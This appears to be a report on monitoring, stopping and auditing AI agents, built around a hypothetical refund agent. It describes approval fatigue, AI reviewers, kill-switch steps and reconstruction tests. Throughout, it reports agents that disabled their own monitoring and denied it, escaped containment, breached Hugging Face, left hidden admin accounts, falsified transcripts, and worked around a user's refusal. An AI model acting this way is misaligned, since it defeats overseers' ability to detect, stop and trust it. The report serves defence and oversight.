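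Reviewing a random 5% of the day's 500 refunds means checking 25, which takes two and a half hours. If five refunds a day are wrong, the sample has a 95% chance of missing each one and misses all five on 77% of days. The reviewer would find the first wrong refund after a little over four days on average, by which time the fault would have cost about $1,300. A 10% sample shortens the average time to about two and a half days but takes five hours a day to review. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every wrong refund in the sample.

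For a known kind of mistake, searching all the records is better than checking a sample. If every payment entry includes an order number and an item, a program can list every item the agent refunded twice on a given day, in seconds and without missing any. People should spend their time on mistakes that nobody has written a rule for, such as refunds for lamps that are intact in the customer's photograph.

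Even when a program picks out the suspicious cases, part of the sample has to stay random to show what the program misses. In its own monitoring, OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that its first automatic screen marks as harmless on to the next stage of review, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

For the retailer, reviewing 25 sampled refunds and 20 approvals a day at six minutes each takes four and a half hours, and checking the totals six times might add half an hour. One person could do that and still have time for other work.

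### How carefully people approve requests

The plan depends on the supervisor reading the 20 requests, and the evidence on that is discouraging. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who have to click "approve" many times tend to stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, used to ask by default before running commands or changing files.

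Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. Most were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. The company therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to do programming work and replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

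Testers in an artificial environment had less to lose than people working on their own systems, so they may have been less careful, but they also knew that somebody was evaluating them. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace most of these requests with an automatic reviewer. Even if careful owners did three times as well, they would still miss more than half.

Evidence from real work is consistent with this but less conclusive. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects, 11,429 reviews in all. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Across ten stages of experience, it rose by 14.5 percentage points from first to last, and comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of code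 written by people fell over the same months in the same projects.

Reviewers who grew more approving also tended to comment less, which fits declining attention better than a fair response to better code. The agents' code may still have improved, since all the main products received updates in 2025, but Yu and colleagues did not measure its quality directly. The reviews took longer to arrive, a median of 13.5 hours compared with 3.9, probably because the requests waited in a queue.

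Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. User review played a part in 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31 the request was unclear because it showed a command instead of the command's effect on the files. All the reports involved damage, so they can't show how often automatic approval goes wrong.

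Fewer and better approval requests should help. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its requests for single actions. People may reject plans partly because they want something different, but they do seem to read the plans. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an 84% drop in requests when Anthropic let the agent act freely inside a closed environment, but adds that this is safe only if somebody has set up the environment correctly.

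For the armchair refund, the supervisor's screen should show the photograph, the order, the card, the result of the search for an earlier refund, and any attempt the check has already refused. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes requests that state the action without recommending approval, a sensible precaution when the supervisor is in a hurry.

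Supervisors also need to check what an agent does after they refuse a request. One programmer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent continued with another approach, and the programmer could not tell whether it still respected the limit. Once the supervisor has refused a refund on an order, the retailer could send any further refund request on that order to a person for review, whatever the amount.

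### Aegis, a program that checks every call

Programs suit the 480 smaller refunds because they don't tire. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a program that extracts the text from each tool call's arguments, scans it for signs of risk and applies the company's rules before the call reaches the tool.

This is the program that Nian and colleagues, who include two of the three people who wrote *AEGIS*, tested for delay and mistaken stops. It also blocked all 48 attacks in their test set before they had any effect. The attacks fell into seven categories, including planted instructions, unauthorised tool use and data theft.

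The median delay of 8.3 milliseconds is too small to matter for refunds, although the slowest 1% of calls took at least 23 milliseconds longer. The mistaken stops, which affected 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, take more time. At six minutes each, about 12 mistaken stops a day on payments and emails would take a person over an hour.

The perfect score is harder to interpret. Even if the 48 attacks had been a random sample of all possible ones, a program that missed 6% of attacks would have about a one-in-twenty chance of catching all 48. But the people testing the program chose the attacks, so the set may contain the kinds that the rules already cover. It also can't show how the program does against somebody who studies the rules to find a gap. A separate team would have to write new attacks without seeing the rules.

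The retailer's main problem also differs from an attack. When the agent paid for the lamp twice, the request named a real customer, a real card and a modest amount, so a scan for signs of risk would have found nothing. The retailer needs its own rule that looks up earlier payments for the item and refuses a second one. It would also have to measure false alarms on its own refunds, because the harmless calls in the test were database queries, file reads, web requests and text processing.

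### What AI reviewers catch and miss

A rule catches only problems that somebody anticipated, but a second AI model can read a request in context and may notice, for example, that a refund makes no sense. Anthropic now uses such a reviewer by default in most versions of Claude Code. It blocks risky commands, and after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent has to go back to asking the user for approval.

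In Anthropic's experiment, the AI reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and its rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. People refused only six commands that the reviewer let through, so having a person check every request as well would have raised the share blocked from 89% to just under 90%. The commands were clearly dangerous, though, and a person may add more when the danger depends on something the model can't see. Anthropic's post gives no rate for harmless commands that the reviewer blocked, which matters because people also learn to switch off a reviewer that blocks too much.

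Deliberate attacks are a harder test. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming sessions, and Anthropic improved the reviewer in response, reducing the share of attacks it missed from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Because a change can make a reviewer miss attacks it used to catch, Anthropic has to rerun the old tests each time. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* mentions another study in which automatic reviewers missed agents exceeding their permissions when the user's instructions were ambiguous.

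Results from ordinary use tentatively favour the AI reviewer. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the AI reviewer. The comparison is limited because users chose their own mode and may have done different work in each, and because a model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

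Suppose an AI reviewer catches 80% of wrong refunds and wrongly flags 2% of good ones. If five of the 500 refunds are wrong, it flags four of them and about ten good ones. A person can check those 14 flags in under an hour and a half, while checking all 500 refunds takes 50 hours. But people who see mostly false alarms start to dismiss true ones, as Anthropic's staff did with some warnings about training tasks.

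The reviewer should not depend on the agent for its information. It needs direct access to the policy, the photograph and the payment system's own entry, because an agent's mistaken reasoning can mislead a reviewing model too. The agent must also be unable to change the reviewer's settings or switch off its alerts. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had weakened internal monitoring systems while carrying out tasks, and that one agent then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

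### OpenAI's alert rules and the results since August

An alert helps only if somebody has the duty to act on it. In its August report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said that its monitors examine models' reasoning, tool calls and sequences of actions, and that it aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something worrying. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company was also working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers the page.

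On 27 June the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test, and it went on. Under the new rule on pausing, they would have had to show that the alert was false to keep the test running, and their own findings contradicted that.

A retailer could copy the rule with little downside, since pausing a refund agent only makes customers wait. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart for some of its work. If the retailer allowed 30 minutes each for checking, notifying and deciding, a fault could run for up to 90 minutes and put $5,625 at risk, though the retailer's $5,000 spending limit would take effect first.

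OpenAI claimed in its August report that current monitoring would have given more than a day's warning of the breach, but described no test of this. Two months later, it published results from replaying the recorded activity in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). In the replay, the alert came around 30 minutes after the agents escaped their closed environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

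That supports the claim, but OpenAI ran the replay itself, and nobody outside the company has published a check of it. Thirty hours before the breach was the evening of 9 July, but OpenAI's own table shows agents reaching the internet early on 8 July, almost two days earlier. Unless the alert came much earlier than "more than 30 hours" suggests, the replay timed the response to a later escape. These monitors were not running in the original tests.

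A live case in September is better evidence. During training, a model reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed. According to Business Today, the monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In the spring, 40 days passed between when staff first noticed a problem and when a security incident was opened. The refund agent would issue 19 refunds in 18 minutes.

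However, quick detection did not prevent the escape. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reports that the security upgrades OpenAI had made after the Hugging Face attack were not enough. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes monitoring as one defence alongside model training, closed environments and safeguards that block actions.

### What it takes to stop an agent

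Noticing a fault in 18 minutes is of little use if the agent then keeps working. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch failed in the September incident. Stopping an agent means ending everything that it started and everything that can act on its behalf, which for the retailer involves six steps:

1. Block the agent's calls at the program in front of its tools. This deletes nothing and takes effect at once.
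2. Save the records that the next steps could destroy: the agent's working memory, the queue of pending refunds, and entries still waiting on its machine. Suspend scheduled deletion as well.
3. Revoke every credential, including the permission from the head of customer service that lets the agent obtain new tokens.
4. Halt any agents it has given work to, such as the one that judges photographs, and ask the warehouse company to halt collections.
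5. Cancel queued, scheduled and repeated requests.
6. Watch the payment system's own log for new entries, and list the refunds that were half finished.

Blocking the agent's calls comes before saving records because saving can take an hour, and in that time the agent would send another $3,750. If the retailer has no program to block calls, it has to choose between losing some records and losing more money. If the agent can send files to strangers, the retailer should stop it first.

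The third step is easy to leave incomplete. If the retailer withdraws only the current token, the agent's software requests a new one. If the retailer withdraws the permission but the payment system doesn't check back with the authorization server, a token already issued works until it expires. With ten-minute tokens, that allows about ten more refunds, or $625. The inventory of credentials also has to be complete, since nobody can revoke a key that isn't on it.

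OpenAI's July response shows that accounts and other material created by agents can remain after responders first try to stop them. On 5 July OpenAI took the compromised package service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and preserved the service's storage, which later helped it reconstruct events. But on 19 July agents in a separate test regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left in the service. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 that day, but an administrator account that an agent had created at 16:48 existed until 00:55 the next morning. In the first hours of 20 July they removed 22 such accounts and disabled 311 areas that the agents had used for messages. OpenAI is now building a single tool to find and halt tests by type of task or agent.

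A refund agent will rarely leave hidden accounts behind, but it can leave unfinished work in other systems. Suppose it has sent 40 refunds to the payment system to be retried at midnight. Switching off the agent at 5 p.m. doesn't cancel them, because the payment system already has them. The retailer should time a full stop on a quiet morning, with a $1 test refund in the queue, and add the result to the time it takes to notice a fault, to estimate how long a fault could last.

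It is hard to tell how many companies could do this. *The Audit Trail That Doesn't Exist* (2026), an article from the market research company IDC, reports that 35% of companies cannot shut down a rogue agent once they have deployed it, and that 60% of security leaders lack basic controls to contain agents. It gives no sample size, dates or question wording for either figure. Its author directs content marketing at IDC, which sells guidance on the subject. "Cannot shut down" might mean that a company has no way to switch an agent off, or only that the respondent had never tried.

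## Testing the records before giving an agent more authority

A company can't know whether its records are usable until it tests them, just as it can't know whether it can switch off its agent until it tries. Coverage and fidelity scores are based on counts of fields, but they don't measure whether a person could find the right entries and read them correctly. The retailer can test this by staging a mistake and asking someone to explain it using only the records.

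### One wrongly paid refund

The exercise needs an event whose explanation somebody already knows. The retailer can use a past mistake if it has settled what happened, or staff can stage one and choose its cause. Of the three possible explanations for the lamp refund, the easiest to stage is that the agent looked for an earlier refund before billing had posted it.

1. At 10:00 a finance employee refunds $48 to a test customer for a lamp. Billing will not post the refund until 10:40.
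2. At 10:10 the test customer asks the agent for a refund on the same lamp. The agent searches billing, finds no earlier refund and pays at 10:12.
3. Whoever staged the event writes down the explanation and seals it.
4. Three weeks later, about as long as the real duplicate went unnoticed, an examiner receives the order number and a complaint that the customer got the money twice.
5. A colleague times her until she has written down what happened, whether it was allowed and who was responsible, with the entry that supports each answer.

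The examiner must not have built the agent or run any of the logs, because she would fill gaps in the records from memory. An accountant from another department would do. She gets the refund rules and the access she would have in a real case, but she can't ask the developer for help. She should also get several cases at once, including one that the agent handled correctly, so that she doesn't assume every case contains a fault.

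The correct answer is that the agent followed the retailer's rule, even though the refund was paid twice. The rule requires only that billing show no earlier refund, and at 10:11 it showed none. The head of customer service wrote the rule assuming that billing was up to date, and the billing administrator runs the posting schedule, so one of them has to change the rule or the schedule. An examiner who writes that the agent broke the rule has failed the test.

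The retailer could require four things for a pass:

- all three answers match the sealed explanation
- an entry from outside the agent's own software confirms the payment
- the examiner used only records that she could open herself
- she finished within two hours

There is a time limit because in a real case the retailer might suspend the agent until it had an answer, and a two-hour suspension would keep about 125 customers waiting.

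With the retailer's original logs, the examiner should write "cannot tell" for the second question. She would be right, and the records would fail. After the repairs to the logs, a first attempt might go like this:

| Minutes | What the examiner does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Searches for the order number | Two payments, one from a finance employee and one from the agent |
| 12 | Searches for the agent's trace identifier | All 24 entries |
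| 20 | Reads the billing search of 10:11 | No earlier refund found |
| 25 | Asks the billing administrator when the first refund was posted | No reply |
| 95 | Gets access to the billing ledger | Posted at 10:40 |
| 110 | Writes her answers | All three correct |

The records still fail the test, because she waited 70 minutes for somebody to let her see a single posting time. In a real case the administrator might be on holiday. The retailer would copy the posting time into its log store and repeat the test with a new case.

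Other failures are likely too:

| What goes wrong | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The examiner repeats the agent's case note, which is wrong | She had no quick way to compare it with the payment system |
| The entries stop before the event | A system deleted them early, or they never arrived |
| She finds the right login but names the wrong person | The list of names is out of date |
| She can't read the entries without the developer | The fields hold codes that nobody has explained |
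| She gives a confident answer to a case that the records can't settle | The form had no space for "cannot tell" |

Passing the exercise once is weak evidence that the records are good enough. If they were good enough for only 55% of cases, the examiner would still pass all five cases about one time in twenty. The retailer should therefore keep repeating the exercise with different causes.

The retailer can also run a much smaller check every day. tl;dr sec, a security newsletter, summarises a proposal to feed made-up events into a company's controls to find any that have failed unnoticed. The retailer could send a $1 test refund each morning and have a program check whether all the refund's entries arrive.

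### Six days at OpenAI

Two investigations of the Hugging Face incident show how reconstruction goes when the event is real and there is no prepared answer to check against. In one, two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between 30 July and 16 August. METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models.

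OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. These covered which models took part, what the agents did, how they reasoned and cooperated, and whether they concealed anything. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the breach had spread, or how well the company was investigating it. The report could therefore describe much of what happened, but could not identify who at OpenAI was responsible.

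The team began with about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's run. During the first visit, OpenAI added about 200 more, along with 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, most of which were fragments of files. In its first draft, the team said it could not draw confident conclusions. On the second visit, the team traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them and found that the transcripts contained only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI, which had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, repeated the analysis on a larger scale and estimated that they contained about 30% of it.

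For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected with a simple search for agents that had used the board, which brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators sampled 100 messages and had an AI model look for the action that wrote each one. The model found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely author for six more. METR concluded that the transcripts held a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The team learned that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts only after it had this fuller set.

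The retailer should follow the order of these steps and measure how complete the records are before anyone interprets them. It should also draw the sample from a list that the agent's team doesn't control, such as the payment company's. Even if all 100 sampled refunds appear in the log, as many as 3% of all refunds could still be missing from it.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The investigators found moments when an agent had happened to see the real time, for instance in a web server's reply, and used them to estimate the times in between. In about 139,000 tests, they hid a known time and estimated it from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, but the worst estimate was about nine hours off. Errors were largest near the start or end of a run and where known times were far apart.

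### How the investigators judged the AI model's work

Agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and many transcripts were longer than several books. Three people could not have read it all in the time available, so they relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model scanned every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour and rated each finding from one to five. Other copies of the model then read the highest-rated findings and a random selection of the rest, and wrote well over a thousand pages about them.

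The investigators checked what they could by hand. They missed some of the model's errors for a while and expected that others remained. They believed that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the model's errors. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which may have made the agents look better than they were. An early scan for deception also missed the falsified tool results, which the team found only through follow-up work.

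About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model that METR's investigators used. The investigators did not notice it lying to them, but could not rule it out. A company that uses AI to search its logs should therefore choose a different model from the one its agent runs on. It can also mix staged cases into the logs and count how many the model finds, a check that METR's team did not have.

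The team could not rule out falsification too subtle for it to have detected, and it didn't know why so many runs ended early on 12 July. It considered it unlikely, but not impossible, that agents had altered the message board before OpenAI copied it.

METR also disclosed that its investigators worried a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders again. This worry affected some decisions about drafting and redactions, though the investigators stand by their conclusions. The retailer's examiner would face similar but weaker pressure if she reported to the manager who wants the agent to do more.

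### The same days in Hugging Face's records

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company ran AI models over more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct the incident in hours rather than the usual days. At ten seconds an event, one person would have needed about 47 hours just to read them.

Hugging Face's first attempt failed because the safety filters of commercial AI providers blocked the material, which contained real attack commands. The company switched to running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own machines. This also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in-house. The company advises others to have such a model tested and ready before they need it.

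Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a later timeline that covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 groups over four and a half days. Hugging Face took most of the timeline from the agents' own logs, which it retrieved from an outside server while stopping the intrusion, and matched them with its platform's logs. Because the agents and the platform kept separate logs, Hugging Face could check each set against the other. But it had the agents' logs only because its responders managed to retrieve them, and its total includes only the actions it could recover.

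Most of the 17,600 actions failed, according to Fortune (2026), so a log of only successful actions would have left out most of the incident. The records also did not show who was responsible. On 16 July Hugging Face still didn't know which model was behind the agents, and the two companies identified it only by comparing their findings, so neither could have passed the retailer's exercise alone.

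### Recovering who wrote what when the logs are gone

Text often gets separated from its records, for example when somebody pastes an agent's paragraph into an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an auditor could recover from the text alone. Its method, implicit execution tracing, marks the text while the agents write it.

A language model chooses each next word, or part of a word, from a list of likely candidates. The method gives every agent a secret key that slightly favours some candidates, depending on the preceding words. An auditor who holds the keys can measure how well the text fits each one, averaged over a sliding window of words. The auditor then puts a boundary where the gap between the best-fitting key and the second-best changes sharply.

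In tests with teams of four to six agents, the method attributed 82 to 87% of the text to the right agent. Two older marking methods, adapted for comparison, got 74 to 84% right, and language models guessing from the wording alone got at most 32%. The marks did not significantly change the agents' scores on arithmetic and school mathematics.

A second, harder test measured whether an AI reviewer could name the agent that had caused a task to fail. With the agents' names in the transcript, the reviewer was right in 33 to 54% of cases, depending on how it went through the transcript. When the researchers removed the names, it was right in 21.5 to 24.5% of cases with the marks and 0 to 4% without them. The marks helped, but even with them the reviewer blamed the wrong agent about three times out of four.

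This method can't replace logging. It works only if every agent carried a mark beforehand and the auditor has the keys, and a company that can arrange this can also switch on a log. It covers only text, but a refund consists of an amount and a card number, and no pattern of words would show whether anybody had approved it. Heavy rewriting wears the marks away, and the researchers did not test whether somebody could forge them. Nian and colleagues, who wrote *Auditable Agents* and include two of these researchers, accept that recovery can't check whether an action followed a rule or repair altered records, and call it no substitute for good logging.

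It could still help with text that leaves the company. If the refund agent and the agent that judges photographs wrote a letter to a customer together, the marks might show which one promised a free replacement.

### Permissions that depend on the test

Before widening any of the agent's permissions, the retailer can require the exercise to pass with the evidence needed for the wider permission's tier. Passing at the old tier isn't enough, because a retailer with good records of lookups may still be unable to prove an approval.

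The retailer can test a permission before granting it by letting the agent propose the action while a person carries it out. The agent's software and the approval system write the same entries as they would if the agent had the permission, and a mistake does no harm.

Every permission should also expire unless its owner renews it. Normally a permission lasts until somebody remembers to remove it, so a forgotten one leaves an agent with more authority than it needs. If a permission with an expiry date is forgotten, the agent goes back to only proposing actions. The software should warn the owner a couple of weeks ahead so that customers don't suffer when somebody forgets a date.

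A pass describes the agent and its records on the day of the exercise. Some changes make it out of date at once.

| Change | What it can affect | What to run again |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Which of its rights the agent uses | Every case, before the new model serves customers |
| New tool | Actions that no log covers yet | One harmless call, then every case that uses the tool |
| New data source | Which records explain a decision, and how long they last | Cases that depend on what the agent read |
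| New handoff to an agent or company | The delegation chain and the shared identifiers | A case that starts with one party and ends with the other |
| New log software or format | Every field | Every case |

The model is the easiest of these to overlook, because a supplier may replace it without the retailer changing any settings. An alert based on the model version in each entry would notify the agent's owner of the change.

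### Refunds to a new bank account

Suppose five customers a day have closed the card they paid with, and a clerk sends their refunds to a bank account instead. The retailer would like the agent to do this but can't reliably get money back from a stranger's account, so the new permission belongs in tier 3 and needs a recorded approval before each payment.

For two weeks the agent proposes these refunds, a supervisor approves them, and the clerk still pays them. This gives the retailer 50 ordinary records. Staff then stage five test cases. In one, the supervisor approves a refund to one account and the clerk, acting as the agent, pays it into another.

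The examiner gets four cases right but fails the one that depends on which account the supervisor saw, because the approval entry contains the amount and the order number but not the account. The retailer adds a keyed hash of the account number to both the approval and payment entries. It then stages five new cases, since the examiner already knows the answers to the old ones, and she gets them all right.

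The head of customer service then grants the permission for 90 days, with a limit of $200 a refund and ten refunds a day, so the retailer could lose at most $2,000 a day. On day 60 the supplier announces a new model. If the retailer can stay on the old version until the new one passes the exercise, customers notice nothing. If it can't, these refunds go back to the clerk, and the program in front of the payment system holds the agent to a lower spending limit for the rest until the new model passes. On day 90 the permission ends unless she renews it.

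### Delay, small companies and paperwork

The most obvious objection is that this testing slows useful work, and it does. In the example, customers without a card waited at least two more weeks for an improvement that might have worked on the first day. The testing also takes staff time. If the examiner needs ten hours for five cases and colleagues need five more to stage them, a retailer that runs the exercise seven times a year uses 105 hours.

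The upgrade frees the 250 hours a year that a clerk spends on five refunds a day at twelve minutes each, but the supervisor spends 125 hours approving them at six minutes each. The net saving of 125 hours barely exceeds the 105 hours of testing, so this retailer could reasonably leave the job with the clerk. With 50 such refunds a day, the saving would be 1,250 hours for much the same testing. Testing takes little time relative to the saving when an agent uses a permission often and a lot when it rarely does, which is a fair reason not to grant rarely used permissions.

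When delay does harm, as with an agent that blocks fraudulent payments, a company may have to widen the agent's permission first and test the records within days. In that case, it should set the wider permission to expire very soon.

In a small organisation, the person who set up the agent may also be the bookkeeper and the only administrator. The organisation can ask its outside accountant to act as examiner, or swap examiners with another business. It can also pick a refund during the sales demonstration and ask the supplier who approved it. A shop with 20 refunds a day may not need any of this, because somebody can check every refund in two hours.

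The hardest objection to answer is that the tests can become paperwork. A company can run the same easy case every quarter, pick a friendly examiner and file the result. Sealed answers, new cases and an examiner who reports to someone other than the agent's owner all help, but a manager who wants a pass can usually still arrange one. If every case passes for a year, the cases have probably become too easy.

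Nian and colleagues answer the complaint that auditable agents cost too much by pointing to selective recording, encryption, and the small delay their checking program adds. These points address computing overhead but not staff time. The researchers acknowledge that they have not fully audited any deployed system. No experiment yet shows that a rule like the retailer's reduces losses.

### The Auditability Card

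*Auditable Agents* proposes a short form, the Auditability Card, on which the makers of an agent system state what its records can support. The form is based on model cards, the brief standard documents that developers publish with AI models. Five of its six questions cover the properties that an audit depends on, and the sixth covers what happens when logs fail. Nian and colleagues fill in a partial card for AEGIS, the program that checks tool calls. The last column does the same for the refund agent after its repairs.

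| Question | AEGIS | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions does it record? | Tool calls with arguments, output, time and decision | All 24 calls in a refund |
| Which stages does it cover? | Allowed, blocked, waiting and approved calls, but not delegation chains | The same four, plus repeated requests |
| Which rules can a machine check? | Rules about the fields of a call | Five refund rules; a person still judges the photograph |
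| What chain of responsibility does it show? | The immediate caller and session; the earlier chain only in part | From the head of customer service to each system |
| What protects the record? | Signed, hash-chained entries | Hash-chained entries, hourly fingerprints held outside, and the payment company's own records |
| What happens if logs are missing? | No built-in recovery | Payments stop after a short time; nobody can recover lost reads |

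The card is useful to a buyer because it exposes weak answers. The AEGIS column has two, on delegation and on missing logs, that a sales page might leave out. Nian and colleagues want research papers and benchmarks to include the card, and suggest agent frameworks could fill in part of it automatically from their settings.

Its weakness is that every answer comes from the people who built or run the system. The retailer could add a seventh row for the latest reconstruction exercise, giving the date, the examiner's name, the number of cases passed, the longest time taken, and any change to the agent since. The head of customer service would need the card in front of her to renew a permission. If the supplier had replaced the model since that exercise, she would have to order a new one first.
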